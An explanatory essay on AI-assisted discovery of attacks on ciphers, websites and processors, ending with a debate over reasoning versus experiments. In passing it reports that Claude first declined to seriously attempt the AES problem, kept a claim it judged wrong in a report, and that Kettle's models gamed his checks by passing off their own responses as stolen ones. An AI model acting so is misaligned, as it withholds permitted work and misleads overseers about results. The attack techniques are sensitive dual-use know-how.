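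The idea, as explained by Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, depends on how AES replaces each byte with another. It takes the byte's reciprocal, in a special arithmetic with only 256 numbers, then applies a linear map and adds a constant. In this arithmetic, addition is the bitwise operation ⊕. The attacker has a list of values to which AES has added the unknown key byte. Adding two of them together cancels that byte. Undoing the linear map and taking the reciprocal then gives

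g = s²/d ⊕ s.

The attacker can calculate each g from the encrypted messages, and the table supplies each d. The unknown number s is the same for the whole list, so every g is 1/d multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. Subtracting two values of g removes the shift, and dividing one such difference by another removes the multiplier. The attacker can then compare the result with the table without guessing the key byte. Claude called this step a Möbius Bridge, after the mathematical name for functions built from reciprocals, multiplication and shifts.

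The idea alone would not have made the attack faster. The attacker's list and the table are in different orders, so comparing them requires a fingerprint that doesn't depend on order. The obvious way to calculate one takes about 2^19 operations each time, which would cancel the saving. Claude found several shortcuts that reduced the total to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts, compared with 2^99 in 2013. This makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. Nasr and Carlini timed the main steps on a real processor, which suggested a speedup of about 360 times, or about 115 times if the older attack uses the same shortcuts.

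The attack remains wholly impractical. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

### How Claude got there

At first Claude would not seriously try, because it considered an improvement on AES impossible. The researcher replied that models tend not to try when they think a problem can't be solved, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the software that directed its agents so that they would look for new ideas. The change led to some progress on six rounds, and the researcher asked why Claude wasn't attempting seven.

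After that, the researcher sent only three substantive prompts, using one to ask for new attacks instead of simple ones, one to refuse to let Claude switch to another cipher, and one to repeat that easy results were not the goal. Claude found the Möbius Bridge attack about three days later and refined it over the next few days. By then it had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments).

None of the prompts contained a cryptographic idea, but Claude would probably have given up without them. The researchers in Graz had delayed testing for Meltdown for a similar reason. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) also points out that Claude did not choose on its own to study AES.

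The session that produced the idea is unusually good evidence on whether AI can discover new attack classes, because the agent was told to invent a new family of attacks on six-round AES, as original as differential cryptanalysis was in 1990. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) is an account of the session, edited for clarity by Claude. The agent could not use any of five known families as its main approach, including attacks that use large precomputed tables. Other agents had already tried about 200 variants of known attacks, and none beat the published ones.

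The agent decided to study the cross-ratio, a number calculated from four bytes:

(a ⊕ c)(b ⊕ d) / ((a ⊕ d)(b ⊕ c)).

Taking reciprocals or adding a key byte leaves the cross-ratio unchanged, but the linear map inside AES scrambles it. The agent aimed for a predictable pattern lasting four rounds but found one lasting only two. After about 19 minutes, it concluded that following an algebraic property of single bytes through the cipher could not produce a new family of attacks.

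Later agents turned this work into the improved seven-round attack. Claude had been asked for a new class of attack, but this one belongs to a family the instructions had ruled out. A single short session against one of the most thoroughly studied ciphers is little evidence of what AI could achieve elsewhere, but it does show that asking for a new class isn't enough to get one.

### Checking an attack that nobody can run

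Anyone can check the HAWK attack by giving the program a public key and testing whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. The AES attack would take about 2⁸⁹ steps, so nobody can run it. Claude developed it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been faster.

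Nasr and Carlini tested the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES, they tested only part of the attack, giving the program the correct table entry and a suitable pair of messages. Finding either would take a real attacker an enormous amount of work. With both, the program recovered the key in all 50 trials. For one key, they also tried all 2³² values of four of its bytes, and only the correct value matched the fingerprint.

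A proof checked by the program Lean also shows that false matches are extremely rare, but it assumes random data and applies to the full fingerprint, while the attack stores a shortened one. The cryptanalysis therefore still relies on experimental measurements to estimate how often the real attack produces false matches.

Claude's own checks were not always strict enough. While reviewing its report on the cross-ratio, Claude found that one claim about the round keys was "wrong as stated", but left it in because a charitable reading made it roughly right.

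Claude's attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, was much easier to confirm. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps. Claude's attack uses fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic could choose a random key, run the attack and see whether it found that key, so the company was much more confident in this result than in the AES one. It had not yet worked out exactly how many messages the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover. Claude also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another cipher.

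In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers verification the new bottleneck. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look real than ones that are. Formal proofs help, but an expert often has to check that the theorem states the right thing. Most of this checking is unnecessary when the result is an attack that can be run. The model can also run the attack itself and discard its mistakes before anyone else spends time on them, so fast reasoning helps most where such a test exists.

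### New classes or better versions of old ones?

Green thinks the HAWK attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. It combines van Gent and Pulles's method, an algorithm that Léo Ducas published in 2023, and a symmetry that previous attacks had not used. NIST had publicly encouraged more research on this problem. Insight limited the discovery, but the discovery lag was short. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, about 13 months after the last ingredient was published.

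The attack is narrow. It doesn't work against Falcon, a related signature scheme, though the same symmetry exists in many other number systems a designer might choose. It is a new technique for one kind of lattice problem, and a smaller advance than the break of SIDH, which threatened any scheme that revealed the same kind of points. Straznickas and Weis say that AI assistance makes it harder to credit earlier work properly, which makes novelty harder to judge.

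The AES attack is clearly a new member of an old family. It had a longer lag, as the structure of AES was already public when the 2013 attack appeared, but nobody combined the two for 13 years. Researchers had automated the search for attacks in this family, but their program missed the improvement, probably because it could only combine steps that people had already described.

Human experts were probably not far behind Claude, however. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to a cryptography archive. They use the cross-ratio to speed up the same 2013 attack, and find it surprising that nobody had examined its usefulness for such attacks. Their paper contains two further techniques and would have been hard to write in a day, so they probably had the idea independently.

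Academics were also working on HAWK. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the key size if four unproven assumptions hold. That would be a far more serious break than Claude's. Ducas, who helped design HAWK, told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme had succeeded in getting people to seriously test a new direction in lattice cryptography.

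A broader test gave similar results. Anthropic and academics from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for measuring how well language models find attacks. According to the security company Aviatrix, it contains 191 tasks, and five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes in its first tier. The models also found a new key-recovery attack on SpoC, an encryption scheme, and an error in the security proof of another, KINDI. These are new flaws in particular designs, and an error in a proof doesn't necessarily lead to an attack.

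Green thought in July that AI had not yet shown the groundbreaking intuition it would need to make real progress against ciphers like AES. He expected AI to do better against public-key cryptography, where too few people have studied the underlying problems to rule out better methods.

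## What has AI discovered by probing real systems?

Websites and commercial processors, unlike ciphers, have no complete public description. An AI system looking for new ways to attack them has to send them inputs and watch what happens, so it depends on experiments as well as ideas.

James Kettle, director of research at the web security company PortSwigger, wanted to know whether AI could invent attack techniques by itself. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, a system that invents techniques and tries them on live websites whose owners have invited such tests. Kettle aimed it at HTTP desync attacks, which he had studied for four years, so he would notice if it merely repeated published work.

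These attacks exploit the way large websites pass requests between servers. A front-end server receives each visitor's request and forwards it to a back-end server over a connection shared with other visitors. Under HTTP/1.1, an old version of the web's protocol that is still common between these servers, little separates one request from the next. If the two servers calculate different lengths for a request, the back-end may treat the end of an attacker's request as the beginning of someone else's. In one severe form, the website matches responses to the wrong visitors and sends the attacker pages meant for other people, often including their login credentials.

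### Why more context made the models less inventive

Kettle first tested whether models could come up with a technique that he had invented but never published. It uses the length limit that almost all servers place on a header, a line of information attached to a request. If the front-end rewrites a header before passing it on, the header's length usually changes, and so does the longest header a client can send before the back-end rejects it. The change in that maximum shows how many bytes the front-end added or removed. In one example, the maximum fell from 64,040 characters to 64,030, which showed that the front-end had added ten bytes.

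When Kettle asked how to detect such rewriting, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time never suggested this method. A narrower question that also ruled out one obvious answer raised the success rate to 5 per cent. He then added a hint, the older trick that had given him the idea. It compares a server's response times for a name of the maximum permitted length and a name one character too long. With the hint, the success rate fell to zero, because the models focused on the timing and missed the length limit, which was the relevant part.

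Kettle doesn't say how many times he asked, so the drop from 5 per cent to zero could be due to chance. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 30 per cent of the time with the same hint, so the weakness may not last.

But the same problem appeared in the main task. Kettle asked a model for requests that would expose bugs in web servers and told it to use only new techniques. He left out the words "desync" and "smuggling" (another name for these attacks) so that he wouldn't steer it towards known methods. Many of the suggestions still looked copied from his publications. The best were old too, but obscure enough that a newcomer might have taken them for discoveries.

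He solved this by giving the model tiny pieces of text that had little to do with attacks. He split 138 technical standards for the web and email into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences and asked for one to five requests inspired by each, which produced 30,000 different candidates. A fragment moved the model away from its usual answers but was too short to determine a new one. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) calls this effect of context particularly interesting.

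### Testing 30,000 ideas

The HTTP Terminator tested its candidates around the clock on 30,000 websites from a single rented server. It sent an ordinary request that always received the same response, then checked whether that response changed when it sent a candidate over a separate connection. If so, the candidate had interfered with another request. Like Revizor's contract, this oracle doesn't describe any particular attack, so it could reveal kinds of desync that Kettle didn't know existed.

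The search found about 700 vulnerable targets. The most productive candidate came from a sentence about "multipart/byteranges", a label that servers use when they send several pieces of a file in one response. The model put the label on a request instead. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to that sentence, and he had never seen this type of header cause a desync. The technique worked on several makes of server and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.

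The model identified the right area to investigate, but its proposal to hide the attack after the marker that ends the last piece of the file failed on every target. A simpler version that didn't split the file into pieces worked, and Kettle needed the tests to find it.

The models were much worse at turning these weaknesses into attacks. Kettle calls their understanding of the subject "terrible". They made beginners' mistakes, such as mistaking a server's correct answers to two separate requests for a vulnerability. Better instructions didn't help. The models also found ways to pass his checks without succeeding, for example by presenting the response to their own request as one stolen from a victim. He moved the checks into code that the models couldn't change, closed the loopholes, and eventually had no false positives.

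With reliable checks in place, an agent improved on the known methods. Attacks meant to mix up responses often fail because the back-end sends two responses together, and the front-end detects the extra one and closes the connection. The agent proposed sixteen remedies, and the system tried all of them on every target, but only one worked. It leaves the hidden request one byte short, so the back-end can't answer until the victim's request arrives. Kettle had spent years on these attacks, but he could not tell by reasoning which ideas would work, and he was surprised that the other fifteen failed.

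### How one surprise led to the next

In the last stage of Kettle's method, which he calls the cascade, each discovery supplies ideas for more. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) describes this stage as the most powerful part of the process.

One cascade began when a bug in Kettle's software garbled a request that the model had written, and the garbled request made an investment website leak part of its memory. The oracle detected the leak only because it happened to change the response's status code. Kettle realised that the system was probably causing other dangerous faults without detecting them, so he added a check for responses that mixed text with binary data.

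This check revealed more memory leaks and a server that sent two responses to one request. Kettle considers this "response forking" effectively a new class of desync because it doesn't require any disagreement about length, but he couldn't exploit it on that server. He added checks to look for other examples, but they instead led to a previously unknown flaw in the widely deployed Apache Traffic Server. The model had triggered the flaw after departing from its instructions and trying a different kind of attack.

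Kettle took part in every step of this cascade. He recognised which oddities mattered and changed the software to look for more of them. He thinks the system might have done some of this alone if he had stored the detection rules as data instead of writing them into the program, so part of his contribution resulted from how he designed the system.

Another cascade began when BeyondTrust, a security company, asked Kettle how to reproduce a flaw that the system had found in its product. While working on the answer, he thought of looking for any unambiguous request that receives two responses. The new check immediately flagged a Meta server, but only because another bug had misclassified an ambiguous request as unambiguous. Kettle investigated anyway and found that when a request stated its length twice, the server treated the length as zero, even if both figures were correct.

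Two of his collaborators used this behaviour to attack another organisation's login server. When Kettle looked into why the HTTP Terminator hadn't found that server itself, he discovered a bug in his software that broke every request that had two matching lengths. The model had invented many such requests months earlier, and only the bug had delayed the discovery. Once he fixed it, one of those requests worked on most of a bank's public infrastructure.

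### Shared-parser confusion

Kettle also had a model look at the evidence for each finding, propose explanations, and consider whether they suggested other kinds of attack. It made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones, even after he told it, "You're not thinking big enough".

The model did better with the multipart results. It observed that the rule about this label was written for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests. In some runs it generalised that an attacker could use a request to exploit any feature meant for responses. Kettle named this shared-parser confusion. It explained behaviour he had seen before, such as servers acting on cookie instructions that should appear only in responses.

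PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) calls shared-parser confusion a new class of vulnerability. The closest earlier work Kettle could find was an attack on Apache's web server by the researcher Orange Tsai, who had not extended the idea to other servers.

That may be right, but it's too early to be sure. The principle identifies one weakness that servers from different makers share, as an attack class should. However, the attacks Kettle demonstrates with it are all desync attacks, which people already knew about, and he only predicts that others will follow. He is also judging his own system, and his employer sells an AI testing product whose design drew on the project. Still, of the discoveries considered so far, shared-parser confusion is the best candidate for an attack class that AI helped find.

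The standards were public and the websites could be tested, so the discovery was limited by insight, but that insight came after an experiment. The model guessed one example from a sentence in a standard, tests showed that it worked on a surprising number of sites, and the model explained why only afterwards. It might not have reached the general principle from the standards alone.

The system proposed the principle, and Kettle recognised its importance and validated it. He writes that "Neither of us would have discovered it alone." Hughes (2026) likewise reports in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* that the strongest results came when Kettle returned to decide which unusual results to pursue. Kettle credits the system with autonomously finding many new triggers for desync attacks, the pattern of two matching lengths, and the incomplete-request technique. These are additions to a known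 class, and finding the pattern of matching lengths also required him to repair his software.

He had also chosen favourable conditions, since web servers respond within seconds, thousands of them were open to testing, and he knew the subject well enough to design a good oracle. He advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to choose topics where automated evaluation is extremely difficult.

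### Thousands of bugs of familiar kinds

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found far more vulnerabilities than the HTTP Terminator, but most of those described publicly belong to old classes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that about a month of testing had produced thousands of vulnerabilities that the model rated as serious. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

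Some of these bugs required careful reasoning. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The bug was in code that ran only if a number was both below one value and above a higher one, which should have been impossible. The model found that an attacker could choose a number so far outside the normal range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around and both comparisons came out true. The system then wrote to an invalid memory address and crashed. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000.

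The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. The flaw appears only when a frame contains 65,536 slices, whereas ordinary videos use a handful. Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of random files, but a fuzzer that alters ordinary videos would be very unlikely to produce such a frame. The model could find the flaw by reading the code, because the program used the same number to label a slice and to mark an empty position.

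Both bugs are memory errors, as are most of those that Carlini and colleagues describe. This is partly because the team looked for memory errors, since most critical software is written in languages that allow them, a standard tool can confirm them almost perfectly, and the team had experience in exploiting them. They also assigned each copy of the model one file to focus on and asked it to find a vulnerability in the program. This works well for finding bugs but poorly for finding weaknesses that arise between two systems, such as those that desync attacks exploit. When they published, maintainers had patched less than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities, so the team kept most of the details secret. Some of the undisclosed bugs may be more original.

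OpenAI's coding agent Codex may have come closer to a new idea. The website Zerohunt reports that in June 2026 the security firm Calif announced an attack that Codex had found by combining two techniques known for ten years. The agent read the code of several web servers and identified that the techniques would work together, which Calif's staff confirmed. If this account is accurate, the attack went undiscovered for years because nobody had connected two published facts. But both techniques were old, so it looks more like a new combination than a new class of attack.

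### AI experiments on processors

AI agents can now also make some of the measurements that processor attacks require. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out hidden details of a processor by writing test programs and running them on the chip. Horn did this by hand for Intel's branch predictor.

ProcReverser divides the work among five agents. One designs an experiment, another reviews the plan, a third writes the program, a fourth diagnoses failures, and the fifth interprets the measurements. Lyu and colleagues gave the system 26 tasks about properties that matter to Spectre attacks, such as finding out how many return addresses the processor can store and whether training the branch predictor in one program affects another program.

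Independent answers were available for 16 of the tasks on the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor. ProcReverser attempted each task five times, and 65 of the 80 attempts were correct. It solved every task at least once except measuring how many instructions the processor runs before discarding them. An attacker needs to know this number because the secret has to leave a trace before the processor discards the instructions.

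Lyu and colleagues withheld the answers from the agents, but the C910's design and earlier measurements of it are public, so the language model may have seen some of them in training. A test on a simulated processor is more convincing because the researchers could change its settings in secret. When they increased the number of return addresses the simulated processor could store from 8 to 16, ProcReverser detected the change. Of 100 attempts on the simulator, 83 were correct. On another commercial chip, SiFive's P550, the system reached at least a partial conclusion on 23 of the 26 tasks, but Lyu and colleagues didn't check those conclusions against independent answers.

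The agents were often too quick to accept an explanation. In one task they had to find out whether the simulated processor fetched data before a program requested it. Reading memory in order took about 7 cycles per cache line, compared with 16 in random order. The agents adjusted their test program three times, kept seeing the gap, and wrongly concluded that the processor was fetching data in advance.

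To prevent such mistakes, Lyu and colleagues had the agents write down beforehand what each explanation predicted, and used ordinary code to reject any conclusion that lacked a necessary comparison. The agents then had to check whether data the program had never read was already in the cache. It almost never was, and they reached the right answer. With this safeguard, the success rate on the C910 rose from 68.8 to 81.3 per cent. Across both platforms, the average number of program runs per attempt fell from about 40 to 23, so better reasoning about evidence also reduced the need for experiments.

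ProcReverser answers preset questions rather than searching for new attack classes. The questions come from the known requirements of Spectre, so answering them all correctly still wouldn't reveal an attack outside that class. Lyu and colleagues have also tested it only on RISC-V processors, not on the Intel, AMD and Arm designs in most computers.

Two related systems from May 2026 automate work on established kinds of attack. The agents in uGen write code that demonstrates processor attacks and adapt it using feedback from test runs. SCAgent uses a language model to help find and analyse side channels in operating systems.

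### Has AI found anything like Spectre?

As of December 2026, no AI system appears to have discovered a hardware attack class comparable to Spectre or Rowhammer. The year's new processor attacks described earlier came from human researchers (interrupt injection, for example) or from a conventional fuzzer (FP-DSS, for example). There could be an unannounced discovery, since chip makers often need time to prepare defences, and Horn's findings stayed secret for seven months.

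One possible reason is that manufacturers keep their designs secret, whereas Mythos Preview could read the source code of most of the programs it examined. This is a disadvantage, but Horn had no access to Intel's designs either, and the HTTP Terminator found hundreds of vulnerable websites without seeing their code. ProcReverser can recover some of the missing information by measurement, but it left three questions unanswered about how the P550 chip predicts branches and returns.

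Training data may also cover hardware attacks less than ordinary software bugs. Kettle's experience suggests that this would limit models more in carrying out attacks than in devising them. The models he used had learned his published work well enough to imitate it, which made their ideas less original. They lacked practical understanding, but he made up for much of that with better tools and strict checks.

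Slow experiments are a better explanation for memory chips than for processors, because studying memory chips thoroughly requires special equipment. ProcReverser's agents tested the two commercial processors over a network connection, without anyone touching the hardware.

It may matter more that few people seem to have tried to find a new class of processor attack with AI. The HTTP Terminator combined a large supply of unusual ideas with an oracle that could detect unfamiliar failures. Revizor has this kind of oracle but generates its programs at random. ProcReverser designs its own experiments, but only to answer a fixed list of questions. A system that combined Revizor's oracle with ProcReverser's ability to design experiments would be a much fairer test of whether AI can find a new class of processor attack.

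Discoveries on the scale of Spectre are also so rare that a short period without one means little. Human researchers took about 12 years to find the simplest form of Spectre, and AI agents have been able to run experiments like ProcReverser's for far less time.

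## How far could a superhuman reasoner go without new physical experiments?

AI systems have so far needed tests to learn which of their ideas about real machines are right. Kettle's agent proposed sixteen fixes for an unreliable web attack, and only one worked. A much better reasoner would presumably make fewer bad proposals, but people disagree about how many tests it would still need. Most of them argue from physics and biology rather than computer security.

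### How much can a reasoner learn from the evidence it has?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues in his short story *That Alien Message* that a superhuman reasoner would need very little evidence. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice stars brightening and dimming in a pattern that forms a binary message. It stops after about four million bits, and the next one begins ten years later. From a few such messages, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

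The history of attacks offers some support for this. The 1989 report on the C shell crash contained nearly everything needed for format-string attacks, and the theorem that broke SIDH had been in print since 1997. People can evidently go ten years or more without noticing what their existing information implies.

But evidence about one thing may contain no information about another, as Yudkowsky himself acknowledges. A computational physicist illustrates this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no webcam video of falling apples would reveal the attraction. Henry Cavendish could measure such a force only with heavy balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out moving air. The physicist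 also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics programs that simulated neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who deduced either theory from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

One commenter replied that a superintelligence might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory, and so have reason to consider it from the start. That may be true, and Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one of several hypotheses. But having the right hypothesis may not be enough. Fogh had the right one for Meltdown and still reached the wrong conclusion, and even a superhuman reasoner could not have determined from the public documents alone which company's chips were vulnerable.

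### Does fast thinking help when experiments are slow?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and simulations don't avoid the wait because somebody has to check them against the real thing. He accepts that AI will speed up science. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistent people sometimes succeed where the smartest fail, because they repeat an experiment until it works. This fits Meltdown quite well, although a computer program can also keep repeating an experiment.

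Kelly's examples are ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics, where experiments are slow or need enormous machines. Most attacks on computers can be tested quickly and without enormous machines. For example, a processor can run a test for Meltdown in a fraction of a second.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would make the whole trip only two and a half times as fast, because the shopping would still take an hour. They think experiments are a weaker limit than this suggests, because a clever reasoner can often replace a slow test with a quick one, combine several tests,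 or find the answer in old observations. It can also prepare for every likely result and skip the test.

Hardware researchers already use some of these shortcuts. The fuzzer that found the Transient Scheduler Attacks took extra measurements only when the first ones looked suspicious. But a quick test can mislead. Counting the bits that flip after very heavy hammering is easier than finding the smallest number of activations that flips one. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* warns that the count is not a direct proxy for that minimum when hammering from both sides, because flips in the two directions have different causes. The researchers learnt this by comparing measurements with simulations.

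Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept removing whatever was slowing them down. The researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows that intelligent people can speed up experiments, but it also supports Kelly's view, because they did it partly by building better instruments.

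Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. Other limits on progress include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and the laws of physics. Amodei expects these to limit AI heavily at first, then less as it invents new ways to experiment.

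Amodei thinks more talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. One of his reasons is that some discoveries come long after they become possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The lags before format-string attacks and the simplest form of Spectre were discovered suggest that the same may be true in security. However, Amodei chose his examples to support his case, and he runs a company that sells AI.

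Astral Codex Ten (2025) describes a more speculative argument that people can't list all of a superintelligence's options. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it can't imagine ladders or helicopters. Similarly, a superhuman reasoner might find a way to measure something that currently seems to require a laboratory. Researchers have already learnt the layout of memory chips by repeatedly accessing their rows, and some processors contain power meters that programs can read. The argument is a good reason not to treat today's equipment requirements as permanent, but it doesn't show how far they might fall.

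### Do attackers need to know too much about the target?

Some people doubt that hardware attacks would be much use even to a superhuman attacker. They argue that Rowhammer works only if the attacker knows the exact hardware and operating system, knows which bit to change, and can run code on the target for minutes or days. It becomes harder if the memory corrects its own errors, and it fails if several separate computers check each other's results.

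These objections apply mostly to using an attack, not to discovering one. A discoverer can buy a computer, examine it however they like, and test it for as long as necessary. They also need less information than the sceptics suggest. cyber.wtf's *Row hammer the short summary* (2016) explains that early testers chose pairs of addresses at random from a large block of memory, and enough pairs fell in the same bank for the test to work in a practical amount of time. Knowing the address formula only makes the search more efficient.

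Attackers have also found new targets. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two teams independently used Rowhammer on the memory of Nvidia graphics cards to take full control of the host computer. Their attacks work only if a memory protection called the IOMMU is off, as it is by default. The sceptics are right that such conditions matter, and a reasoner with no access to the target would often have to guess them. But having to guess limits the use of a known attack class much more than the discovery of a new one.

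### Documents, ordinary computers and laboratories

How much a superhuman reasoner could discover depends heavily on what it has access to. With only documents, it can read everything public and do any calculation, but it can't test the system it wants to attack. With ordinary computers, the kind people buy or rent, it can also run programs. With a laboratory, it can measure currents, shine lasers at components, or control memory chips directly.

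The table sorts known attack classes by the least access a discoverer would have needed to show that the attack works on some real systems.

| Least access needed | Attack classes |
|---|---|
| Documents only | RSA fault attack, return-oriented programming, the attack on SIDH, format-string attacks |
| Ordinary computers | Timing attacks, Spectre, Meltdown, Rowhammer, HTTP desync attacks |
| Laboratory | Radio leaks from cipher machines, power analysis of smartcards, laser attacks on microphones, ColumnDisturb |

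Some of these placements are debatable. For example, documents could not show that an attacker was able to cause the RSA fault. The simplest form of Spectre almost belongs in the first row, because Intel's manuals described most of what it needed. Rowhammer is in the second row because ordinary laptops are enough to demonstrate it. Laser attacks on microphones require a physical experiment, though only with a laser and a phone.

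For AI, going from reading documents to experimenting on ordinary computers is a small step. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) lists physical evidence and validation among the things that would limit science if AI could do nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. It excepts mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where the whole process can take place inside a computer. Attacks on processors are unusual because they exploit physical devices, but the experiment is a program that runs on the device being studied. An AI agent with a rented server can do such experiments without help.

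Tests on ordinary computers can also settle details that reasoning might get wrong. The published Rowhammer test program included an instruction that keeps memory operations in order, which seems a sensible precaution. Seaborn and Dullien found that it was unnecessary and reduced the number of bit flips.

Memory tests can still take a long time, no matter how fast the tester thinks. A typical 8-gigabyte DDR4 module has about a million rows, so testing each row in turn for one 64-millisecond refresh period takes more than 18 hours. The tester can save time by using many modules or testing a sample of rows. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* used 128 randomly chosen rows per module, which is enough to study the general pattern but would probably miss the weakest cell.

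*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) reports that AI agents developed a theoretical result and tested it on a physical quantum system. The paper concludes that greater autonomy will depend on instruments as well as better reasoning. A laboratory that AI agents can control would make some of the discoveries in the table's last row much easier, but only those that involve effects its instruments can measure.

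The table probably overstates how much can be discovered with an ordinary computer. Nearly every security researcher has a computer but few have a laboratory, so many attacks that require a laboratory may still be undiscovered.

### How many tests can reasoning save?

Suppose a chip could have any one of 1,024 hidden designs, all equally likely, and each test gives a reliable yes or no. Checking the designs one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. Somebody who can always devise a test that rules out half of the remaining designs needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

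The difference comes from how much each answer reveals. If the probability of a yes is p, a test provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A test that splits the possibilities in half provides one bit, whereas asking about a single design out of 1,024 provides only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always no. Even an unlimited intelligence can't get more than one bit on average from a yes-or-no test. This is the theoretical limit that Yudkowsky describes in *That Alien Message*.

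Tests with more possible results can reduce the number needed. If every test has four equally likely results, five tests are enough, and a single test with 1,024 results could identify the design immediately. If documents make one design 99 per cent likely, the reasoner can check that one first and needs only about 1.1 tests on average. But it still needs at least one test unless the documents rule out every other design. Someone who attacks without testing first is still experimenting on the victim's computer.

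In their work on address formulas, Zhang and Harris collected 10 million timings to find seven parity rules for a Jetson board. Seven independent rules divide the memory into 128 groups, so about one random pair of addresses in 128 should fall in the same group. A few dozen independent pairs that each share a group would determine the rules, so a few thousand noise-free timings could have been enough. Zhang and Harris had little reason to collect fewer timings because each one is so quick, but clever experimental design saves much more time when each test takes a day.

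*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that extra intelligence adds little where tests are cheap and fast, because a researcher can try a huge number of options. It adds that even a superintelligence has to wait when tests are slow or expensive, and that running them in parallel helps only partly because each experiment builds on earlier ones.

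The claim about easy tests is too strong for attack discovery. A processor has far too many possible states to test them all, even if each test is easy, so somebody has to decide where to look. Whether the claim about waiting holds depends on the problem. In the example with 1,024 designs, the reasoner could number the designs in binary and run ten tests at once, one for each digit. But Horn could not have measured how much history Intel's branch predictor remembered until he had found a reliable way to mislead it.

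The calculation also assumes that the right design is on the list. Before 2016, hardly anyone had considered that a processor might leak the results of work it had discarded. Even a perfect series of tests would not have found Spectre if every design on the list were safe. Better reasoning could help most by adding the right design to the list, a benefit the calculation doesn't measure.

### What if reasoning became a thousand times more plentiful?

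Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is 2, when one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other, people use about 2 per cent more of it relative to the other. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits what more of the other can achieve.

A simple model combines reasoning, R, and experiments, E, with equal weight:

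Y = (0.5Rʳ + 0.5Eʳ)^(1/r).

Y is the amount of discovery, and r is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = √(RE). Y, R and E all start at 1, and then reasoning, R, increases a thousandfold.

| Elasticity | Discovery if experiments stay the same | Discovery if experiments increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 20 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 100 times |
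| 2 | 266 times | 303 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between reasoning and experiments is 0.5, unlimited reasoning could at most double the rate of discovery without more experiments. If it is 2, reasoning can make up for most of the missing experiments. Kelly and Yudkowsky's whole disagreement could therefore be about the value of this number, which nobody seems to have measured for attack discovery.

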